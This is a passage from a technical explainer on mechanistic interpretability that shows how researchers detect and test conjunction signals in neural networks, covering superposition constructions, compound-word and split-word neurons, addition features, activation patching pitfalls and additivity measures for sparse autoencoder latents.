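The next step is to ablate the component, which means removing its contribution and running the rest of the network. Setting a neuron to zero is often too crude. The neuron with a bias of −0.5 also responds to blue alone, so zeroing it would weaken the parts. A more precise ablation changes the neuron's output only on the blue square, from 1.5 to the value that addition predicts, $0.5 + 0.5 - 0 = 1$. If $\Delta$ then falls to zero, the blue square's activation is exactly the sum of its parts. The edit may also change the outputs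 of components between the neuron and the layer under study, so $\Delta$ can fall by more or less than the neuron's share.

In the unused-conjunction and used-conjunction networks, ablating the neuron turns $u + v + w$ into $u + v$. The composite latent still fires at full strength, because its encoder depends only on the blue and square signals. A researcher who measured the latent's activation instead of the contrast would wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't help compute the conjunction. The separate-parts and later-conjunction networks have no component that computes the conjunction before this layer, although the later-conjunction network has one after it. The test doesn't distinguish the unused-conjunction network from the used-conjunction network, because the same neuron writes $w$ in both.

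### Many conjunctions from few neurons

If every conjunction needed its own neuron, networks could compute only a small fraction of the possible ones, since ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs. In 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni asked how few neurons one layer needs to make every pairwise AND readable by a weighted sum. They worked out the answer with Chan in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

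The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the concepts, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron outputs 0 when one concept from its subset is present and 1 when two are. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both "blue" and "square" gives a readout of "blue AND square".

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to a random tenth of the 10,000 concepts. About 100 neurons are then connected to both blue and square.

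| Concepts present | Average output of the 100 neurons |
|---|---|
| Blue, square | 1 |
| Blue, square, large | about 1.1 |
| Blue, large | about 0.1 |
| Large, striped | about 0.01 |
| Blue and ten others, but not square | about 1 |

The reading is accurate when few concepts are present at a time and fails when many are, as in the last row. When few are present, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of concepts. If the concepts already share directions in the layer's input, the layer needs roughly $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. A deep network that repeats such a step many times, correcting errors between steps, needs roughly $m^{2/3}$ neurons per layer. These results give growth rates, not exact sizes, and they assume that each concept is either on or off.

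*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that, in a stricter version of the task, computing $m'$ results requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons and $m' \log m'$ parameters. Adler and Shavit note that the original construction by Vaintrob and colleagues needs less than this because it puts only the neurons in superposition, while the stricter version requires the inputs and outputs to share directions too. Making many conjunctions readable can therefore take far fewer neurons and parameters than passing them all on in compressed form.

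The theory predicts many unused conjunctions because a pair affects later computation only if some later component has weights that pick it out. If each of 10,000 neurons in the next layer read a hundred different pairs, they would use at most 2% of the 50 million pairs. In toy models of this task, a separate readout layer recovers the pairs. Newgas describes that layer as a stand-in for a linear probe, or for later layers that need a large fraction of the pairs. In a trained language model, the researcher's probe may be the only thing that reads them out.

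Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains the unexpected XORs in Llama 2. They also warn that, with sparse autoencoders, even a direction that explains 80% of the variance in a concept may not be good evidence that the model uses it. A latent that reconstructs such a direction would describe the activations correctly even if the model didn't use the direction, like the latent in the unused-conjunction network.

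Superposition also makes the tracing test harder. In the illustration, each of the 100 neurons contributes about 1% of the interaction between blue and square, so ablating them one at a time would make each look unimportant. Ablating all 100 would remove the conjunction, along with about 10% of the signal for "blue and large" and about 1% of the signal for a pair that includes neither blue nor square. The test can still be fairly selective if the researcher ranks neurons by their share of the interaction and ablates the highest-ranked ones as a group.

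### Compound words

The first good candidates for such neurons in real language models came from compound words. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that responded to one of 21 such phrases but not to either of its words in other combinations. A neuron for "social security", for example, would not fire on "social media" or "airport security".

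Many neurons met this condition almost perfectly on the test phrases. On more text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word combinations. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". No single neuron reliably indicated "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed.

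A sum of neurons can also detect a combination that the network has not computed. For example, a probe can find blue squares by adding the activations of the blue and square neurons. Each compound-word neuron, however, is non-additive by itself. A neuron that fires on "social security" but on neither word in other pairs has a positive interaction contrast.

Two other findings fit the AND neuron. In these Pythia models, first-layer neurons receive only the current token, so neurons can respond to a word pair only from the second layer onward. Early-layer neurons also tended to have large input weights and large negative biases, as the idealised construction predicts. But any neuron that rarely fires may have a negative bias, so this pattern is only weak support.

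### Words in several pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues later studied a related case, single words that a tokenizer splits into fragments. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), they found that the last fragment attends to the earlier fragments more than usual in layers 1 and 2, and less than usual in later layers. They could often decode the whole word from the activation at its last fragment, but for 23% of multi-token words they never could.

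Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified particular components of Llama 2-7B that put split words back together. They took words that the model normally receives as one token and split them in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model has put a word back together, its activation near the model's last layer should be similar whether the word arrived whole or in pieces. The cosine similarity between the two activations was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", which was split into "err" and "or".

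The researchers then copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. When two words shared their last fragment, copying the output of layer 1's attention at that fragment closed an average of 53% of the gap to the successful word. Three heads accounted for most of this effect. Together they closed 39%, more than the sum of the 17% closed by one alone and the 7% closed by the other two. A comparable test on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6%.

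When two words shared their first fragment, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings over information about the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the current one, much as in the "blue square" example.

Each comparison changes only one fragment, however, so it doesn't measure the interaction between fragments. When the last fragment changes, part of the MLP's effect could come from that fragment alone. A direct test would run all four combinations of two first fragments and two last fragments and check whether the MLP's output is additive.

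Still, addition alone is an unlikely explanation. The fragment "or" would have to contribute the same vector to "poor", "error" and every other word that ends in it. The sums would also have to be close to the model's learned representations of thousands of whole words, many of them unrelated to the usual meanings of their fragments.

Ablating layer 1's MLP at the last fragment lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. When the researchers scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly. They take this to rule out the MLP retrieving a stored word all at once. But scaling the output doesn't test the thresholds of individual neurons, which apply before the output is computed. Scaling the signal that the attention heads carry from the first fragment would test whether neurons switch on once that signal is strong enough.

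The same division of work appeared in all twelve models tested, though its location varied with how a model encodes position. Models with rotary encodings, which give attention direct access to relative positions, mostly completed the process within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten. In Llama 2, words split into three pieces needed about three more layers than words split into two, and each further piece added less than one layer.

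Models may also build some words in stages. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues conclude in *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) that subwords serve as intermediate units in forming whole words. The parts of a conjunction can therefore be conjunctions themselves, so a component that combines the last two parts of a three-part word may already receive a non-additive input.

### Adding by last digits

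When adding two numbers, a model needs a nonlinear step to detect that the sum ends in 5. Scoring each number's last digit and adding the two scores can't pick out these sums, just as a weighted sum of colours and shapes can't pick out black circles and white triangles. The sums 6 + 9 and 5 + 0 end in 5, while 6 + 0 and 5 + 9 don't, but both pairs contain the same digits and so have the same combined score.

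In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, and traced the connections between its latents. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, using a latent that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This latent activated another for sums that end in 5, and the two pathways combined to give 95.

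The researchers call these "lookup table" features because they act like entries in a memorised addition table. To see what each one responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order, should fire on 200 of these, or 2%.

The feature for 6 and 9 also fired on texts that contained no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so should end at minute 45. In a business table, it fired where costs rose from about \$26,900 to \$35,800, which takes the thousands from 26 to 35, an increase of 9. It also fired on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The number 1959 is not in the citation, so the model had to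 derive it from information it had learned about the journal.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature's role in the citation by changing the model's activations. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the output but weakened the features for the sum enough to change the prediction. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

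Ablating a conjunction can affect the final answer differently depending on the rest of the prompt, even when the same components compute the conjunction. For example, in the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the sum is an intermediate step. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering "9". When other features indicated a longer calculation, the features for 4 + 5 also activated the steps that led to 27.

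The swap from 1995 to 1998 is strong evidence that later computation depends on these features' outputs, but weaker evidence that the model has a separate component for each pair of digits. A transcoder is also a sparse dictionary, so one of its features may combine the activity of many neurons or represent one region of a continuous calculation. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as examples of mechanisms that exist, not as typical ones.

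Other models seem to add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and they propose that the models add by rotation, like the hand of a clock. On a circle for last digits, each unit is 36°, so six is at 216° and nine is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or five. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses circles to add months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February.

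Adding by rotation requires multiplying signals, as in the identity $\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. The interaction contrast for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" would therefore be non-zero even if no component were reserved for that pair. A sparse dictionary trained on the result could still learn one latent for each pair. Tracing the computation back to neurons could distinguish rotation from a lookup table. The neurons that contribute most to 6 + 9 should contribute little to 7 + 8 under a lookup table, but many of them should contribute to both under rotation.

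### How many jobs a neuron has

For each of these conjunctions, a researcher could calculate the contrast of every neuron without training a dictionary. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces whole circuits in neurons, using gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution. How useful the results are depends on whether a conjunction involves a few neurons with clear roles or hundreds that also serve other purposes. Researchers disagreed about this in late 2026.

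Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are understandable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job.

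The essay explains many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions as extensions of an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons usually gain functions this way, a neuron for "blue squares" may also fire on related things, but it should rarely detect an arbitrary second pair. In the random construction, by contrast, each neuron takes part in hundreds of thousands of pairs.

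Cammarata also reinterprets an example of superposition that he and Olah found in 2019, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but he now says that no later neuron reads it. A weighted sum of neurons can look meaningful to a researcher even when the network never computes that sum.

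The compound-word neurons are harder to explain as extensions, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" have little in common. But they came from the early layers of small models, so they may not be typical of current models. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In another Qwen model, they grouped each neuron's activations by the earlier neurons that caused them and the later neurons that used them. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

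The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a search for a conjunction can start with the neurons that fire most strongly.

The number of neurons can still be very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts cover all of the model's predictions, not one conjunction, so they don't contradict the claim that each neuron has a clear function. But they show how many candidates a search may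 have to consider.

The same study found that routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons fired most strongly on only a few kinds of token, largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The researchers haven't yet checked the model that Goodfire tested. The router can also supply one part of a conjunction. If it sends only shapes to an expert, a neuron there that responds to blue will fire only on blue shapes, even though the neuron doesn't use shape. Calculating contrasts for neurons alone would attribute the whole conjunction to that neuron.

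In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

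Given that result, a neuron can fire for several unrelated reasons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when a prompt concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always writes a multiple of one fixed vector, so later layers can't tell from the direction of this neuron's output whether the context was computer security or the Bible. The neuron may respond to the conjunction of "fourth Gospel" and "author", but it passes on only "John". To find out whether the model keeps a signal for the conjunction itself, a researcher has to look at the neuron's output vector as well as the inputs that make it fire.

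Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. If conjunctions work the same way, a researcher could understand each contributing neuron and still see little change after ablating any one of them.

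## Patching the parts and the conjunction separately

Editing a composite latent also edits its parts. Removing it from a blue square therefore reduces the output of all four test networks to 0, and adding it to an input with neither part gives the same output as a real blue square. To find out which signal later layers depend on, a researcher has to edit the parts and the conjunction signal $w$ separately.

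A researcher can delete $w$ from a blue square, write $u + v$ into an input with neither part, or write $w$ alone into such an input. The table shows the output before and after each edit. Its last column gives the output interaction

$$I = y(u + v) - y(u) - y(v) + y(0),$$

where $y(x)$ is the output when the researcher sets the activation to $x$.

| Network | Delete $w$ from a blue square | Write $u + v$ into neither | Write $w$ into neither | Output interaction |
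|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-parts | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Later-conjunction | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 |
| Unused-conjunction | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Used-conjunction | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 |

Only the used-conjunction network responds to $w$. Deleting $w$ brings its output to 0 even though blue and square are still present, and writing $w$ alone produces the output for a blue square. Writing $u + v$ has no effect on its output.

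The later-conjunction network has the same outputs on real inputs, but it responds to $u + v$ and ignores $w$. Its output interaction is 1 because it computes the AND from the parts the researcher wrote in. The separate-parts network only adds the parts, so its interaction is 0. Calculating $I$ from edited activations is important because $w$ appears whenever both parts do on real inputs, so the used-conjunction network would also have an interaction of 1 there.

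The separate-parts and unused-conjunction networks give identical results in every column because no later computation in either network depends on $w$. Only the interaction contrast in the activations can distinguish them.

Researchers should try both deleting $w$ and writing it alone, because either edit by itself can miss ways that a real network depends on $w$. Suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x + v \cdot x + w \cdot x - 2)$. Deleting $w$ from a blue square lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0, but writing $w$ alone does nothing. If the output is instead the larger of $w \cdot x$ and $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x + v \cdot x - 1)$, writing $w$ alone produces a 1, but deleting $w$ does nothing, because the network can still compute the conjunction from the parts.

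### Running the edits in a language model

In a language model, we have to estimate $u$, $v$ and $w$, which we can do with four matched inputs that differ only in colour and shape. The difference $x_{10} - x_{00}$ estimates the blue direction, $x_{01} - x_{00}$ estimates the square direction, and the interaction contrast estimates $w$. These estimates don't depend on the autoencoder, whose own "blue" latent may be a blend.

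Deleting the contrast from the blue square leaves $x_{10} + x_{01} - x_{00}$. Adding the blue and square directions to $x_{00}$ gives the same vector, so the corresponding columns of the table have the same outputs. In a language model, the two edits can give different results because the rest of the run is different. In the run on "blue square", for example, later attention heads can still read "blue" from the previous word. A difference between the two results suggests that information is reaching the output by another route.

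Researchers often copy a value from another run instead of adding a vector. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on a base input and a source input, then give the base activation the source's value along a chosen unit direction $d$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (d \cdot h_{\text{source}} - d \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, d .$$

To change only the conjunction signal, $d$ must be perpendicular to the blue and square directions. Otherwise the patch also changes the parts.

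Running the model for every possible edit takes a lot of compute, so a common shortcut multiplies the edit by the output's gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that the effect of a full-sized edit also depends on how the gradient changes along the way. The shortcut therefore works poorly for conjunctions. In the later-conjunction network, the gradient is zero when neither part is present, because the neuron is below its threshold. The shortcut predicts that writing $u + v$ will have no effect, but this edit raises the output from 0 to 1.

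The same paper warns that a latent's statistical association with a concept need not predict how much editing the latent changes the output. For example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read distance information from the activations of small transformers trained on sequences of brackets, but removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions that the probe relied on had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing equally many random dimensions caused substantial drops, which shows that the models were sensitive to edits of this size. The distance signal resembles $w$ in the unused-conjunction network, since a researcher can read it but the model does not depend on it.

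### Names and positions in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) applied this approach to a task that other researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where it first appeared, and later heads use both signals to avoid copying that name.

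They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that property, minus the average over all prompts. They then approximated each activation as a sum:

$$h \approx \text{average} + p_{\text{indirect object}} + p_{\text{subject}} + p_{\text{order}} .$$

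Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently in the prompts. If blue objects were usually square, the average for "blue" would include some of the square signal. When attributes are correlated like this, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

Each edit changed the indirect object from John to Mary by subtracting the vector for John and adding the vector for Mary. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a prompt about Mary. By this standard, a larger effect isn't necessarily better. At heads that carry information only about the subject, for example, a correct edit to the indirect object should leave the prediction unchanged.

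They also tried composite attributes, with one vector for "Mary is the indirect object and comes first", another for "Mary is the indirect object and comes second", and so on. These vectors could represent an interaction between name and order, but they can also reproduce the separate attributes exactly:

$$p_{\text{Mary, first}} = p_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{\text{first}} .$$

The subject's vector supplies the other half of the order signal.

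The fitted vectors came close to this, with the separate attributes explaining between 91% and 100% of the variance in the composite reconstructions, depending on the type of head and signal. The difference between a name's composite vectors in its two positions also pointed in much the same direction as the difference between the general order vectors. Composite attributes can therefore describe a layer well even if it contains little or no conjunction signal, just as a composite latent can. The unexplained variance, up to 9%, may include a real interaction between name and order. Deleting only that remainder would test whether later heads depend on it.

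Using the first, second and third names in the sentence as the attributes approximated the model poorly, even though those names determine all three of the original attributes. Identifying the indirect object requires checking whether the third name matches the first or the second, and a sum of one vector per name can't express that match.

Autoencoders seemed to learn another description, with latents for small, overlapping groups of names. To compare such different dictionaries, Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to remove one latent and add another. An autoencoder with one latent for each of the about 100,000 combinations of the three attributes would pass this test trivially, because swapping its single active latent replaces the whole activation.

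They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Turning a blue square into a red square removes half of the reconstruction with a factored dictionary and all of it with a composite one. By these measures, the best TopK autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts were competitive with the supervised vectors. Autoencoders with an ordinary L1 penalty did markedly worse.

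A smaller experiment used a model trained on children's stories. The prompts introduced a child who loved an animal and a sport, then ended with "really loved both". When the researchers edited the animal with a supervised vector, the new animal outranked five alternatives in 73% of cases, compared with 77% when they copied the real activation. The correct sport still outranked its alternatives in 83% of cases, compared with 86% before the edit. The two parts could therefore be edited separately, but changing up to eight latents of a TopK autoencoder did not reproduce the full effect.

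### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

The supervised vectors are averages, so their directions don't depend on the effects of patching them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

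Their smallest example has three hidden neurons, which take the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. The output is $-2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Neuron 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0. The input therefore reaches the output only through neuron 3.

Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and patch along $d = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$.

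| Run | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Source | $(5, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| Patched base | $(3, -2, 1)$ | 5 |

The patch reproduces the source's output without changing neuron 3. Neuron 1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch changes neuron 2 by half that amount, giving it a value that no input produces.

The same effect can make an unused conjunction look used. Suppose the output of the unused-conjunction network also includes $r \cdot x$, where $r$ is perpendicular to the other directions and no input activates it. Copying the component along $w$ from a blue square into an input with neither part doesn't change the output. But patching along $(w + r)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $\frac{1}{2}w + \frac{1}{2}r$, which raises the output by 0.5. Someone who had trained this direction to change the output might conclude that the network depends on the conjunction.

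Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the Mary and John task. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. Patching along these directions was meant to make GPT-2 choose the other name. They mainly measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two names. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. They also removed the component of each direction that later computation ignores. For the residual stream, they approximated later computation with the queries of the heads that copy the name.

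| What they patched | Reduction in score difference | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the ignored component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the ignored component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

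The MLP direction had a large effect even though copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the original preference. All three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. A direction trained in an MLP with random weights reduced the score difference even more than the direction in the real MLP did. The effect therefore depended more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything it had learned.

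They expect the problem to be common. When one component passes a signal to a later one through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives that signal, so its neurons usually vary with it even if the MLP plays no part in the task. An MLP also has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so some combination of neurons can usually write to any given direction in the stream. A trained patch can use the neurons' variation with the signal to activate such a combination.

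### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond to the paper's 2023 preprint and reject the word "illusion". They see the effect as a fact about distributed representations and argue that removing the ignored component is a bad test. They applied that test to neuron 3, which clearly produces the output, in a version of the three-neuron network with an output weight of 2 instead of −2. Patching the remaining component changed the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained.

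That figure depends on whether the remaining component, which is shorter than a unit vector, is rescaled before patching. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. At unit length, which they say the original code used, the patch gives an output of 5 and neuron 3 passes the test. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 does. Either way, the test fails to identify the good direction in this network.

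They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch reversed only 4.2% of preferences, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the main measure can exaggerate small changes. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the score difference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address the low reversal rate in their appendix. They wouldn't expect a patch to a single component to reverse many predictions, because four heads write the order signal and three others mainly read it.

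Wu and colleagues were more critical of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction trained on one pair may just force the answer it was trained to produce. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

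Despite their dispute, both groups conclude that the residual stream carries the order signal and that this MLP contributes little. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their patches matched the intended prediction about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The strongest evidence that the MLP patch is misleading is that copying the whole MLP activation doesn't have the intended effect. This comparison doesn't rely on the disputed test.

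### Comparing a patch with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned that comparison into a general check. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, copying the whole activation changes the output by $g \cdot \delta$, while patching along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \delta)$. The effects of patching along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others combined change the output in the opposite direction.

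For example, let $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $\delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 1.21, and copying only the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.21. If $g$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying the component along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This matches the example with $w$ and $r$.

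Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such directions. In one test on film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in the last state before the output of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying a single direction changed the output three times as much as copying the entire state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the entire state instead.

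This result also limits a recommendation by Makelov and colleagues to patch at bottlenecks such as the residual stream. The last state before the output is a complete bottleneck, yet a trained direction can still have an inflated effect there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also uses bottlenecks, but guards against this by choosing subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, regardless of how much patching them changes the output. The interaction contrast has a similar advantage because a researcher can calculate it before running any patch.

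The comparison doesn't catch every misleading patch. In the three-neuron network, copying all three neurons gives an output of 5, the same as the patch along $d$. The only warning sign is that neuron 2 takes the value −2, which never occurs naturally. Patching whole neurons doesn't avoid the general problem either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching a neuron is a special case of patching a subspace.

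The edits to $w$ also produce unnatural activations. No input to the used-conjunction network produces $w$ alone, or $u + v$ without $w$. A later layer might respond to the unusual activation instead of the missing conjunction. Changing $w$ gradually can help, since a real dependence should usually show up before the activation is far outside its normal range. Edits of the same size along random directions are another control.

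### How active latents combine

The output interaction $I$ requires a researcher to choose two parts. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) instead measured interactions among latents already active. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token, then kept or removed different subsets of their contributions. They held the rest of the activation fixed, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. For each subset, they recorded one number, such as the difference between the model's scores for a correct and an incorrect verb.

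Let $g(S)$ be this number when the model keeps the latents in subset $S$. If the latents' effects simply add up, $g(S)$ equals a constant plus a fixed amount for each latent kept. The additivity residual measures the error of the best description of this kind, $\hat{g}(S)$:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(S) - \hat{g}(S))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(g(S))} .$$

In the main experiments, each latent had a 50% chance of being kept. A residual of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95% of the variation.

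For example, in the later-conjunction network with a factored dictionary, a blue square activates a blue latent and a square latent. The output is 1 if both latents are kept and 0 otherwise. The best additive description predicts −0.25 with neither latent, 0.25 with either one alone and 0.75 with both, so its squared error is 1/16 in every case. Dividing this by the output variance of 3/16 gives a residual of 1/3. In the separate-parts network, the residual is 0.

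Ma and colleagues also prove that the residual equals the combined share of all interactions between two or more latents. The share due to pairs is

$$\frac{1}{16\,\text{Var}(g(S))} \sum_{i<j} \bar{I}_{ij}^{\,2},$$

where $\bar{I}_{ij}$ is the output interaction of latents $i$ and $j$, averaged over the possible subsets of the other latents. For the blue square, the only interaction is 1, and the formula again gives 1/3.

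Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so the researchers sampled 384 for each prompt. They fitted the additive description to 256 of these and tested it on the other 128. The median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. When they replaced the rest of the model with a weighted sum, the residual fell to zero apart from rounding error.

Transformers are nonlinear, so a positive residual is unsurprising and its size is more informative. At the main layer tested in each of three models, the median residual ranged from about 0.015 to 0.082 across six tasks, so individual effects explained more than 90% of the variation in a typical prompt. But these subsets contain only latents active on the same prompt, and two of them could still interact strongly even when the average residual is small.

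To test whether the autoencoder's latents were a good way to divide up the activation, the researchers rotated the 16 contributions into 16 other vectors with the same span and the same sum. The original latents had a lower median residual than the rotated vectors in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.0218 with the latents and 0.1196 with the rotated vectors. The difference was much smaller in some other cases, such as deciding which number is greater, where the same model's residuals were 0.0646 with the latents and 0.0656 with the rotated vectors.

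Adding a term for every pair of latents improved predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on unseen subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms gave worse results every time, so the improvement didn't come only from having more terms.

Interactions were much stronger when the researchers combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive description left 64% of the variation unexplained, and pair terms reduced this to 39%. But in 5 of the 14 subject areas, the pair terms slightly or substantially increased the error on unseen combinations.

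The residual also fell between an early and a late layer in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 0.177 to 0.020 for a copying task in Mistral-7B. The residual for rotated vectors also fell in eight of nine comparisons, which suggests that part of the decrease occurs because less nonlinear computation remains after a later layer.

The experiment edits contributions at one layer and measures the output, so a positive residual means that the computation after that layer combines them non-additively, but it doesn't show that the layer already contains their conjunction. For example, the later-conjunction network has a residual of 1/3 even though its activation is only $u + v$. The interaction also doesn't have to come from a neuron dedicated to the pair, because normalisation can make the effect of one latent depend on whether another is present.

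The residual can also be zero even when the layer contains a conjunction that the network uses. Suppose a factored dictionary reconstructs the blue and square signals of the used-conjunction network but misses $w$. The experiment keeps the reconstruction error fixed, so $w$ stays in place and the output remains 1 whichever latents the researcher removes. With a composite dictionary, a blue square activates only one latent, so there is no pair to test and the residual is zero in all four networks.

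## Checking what later layers read

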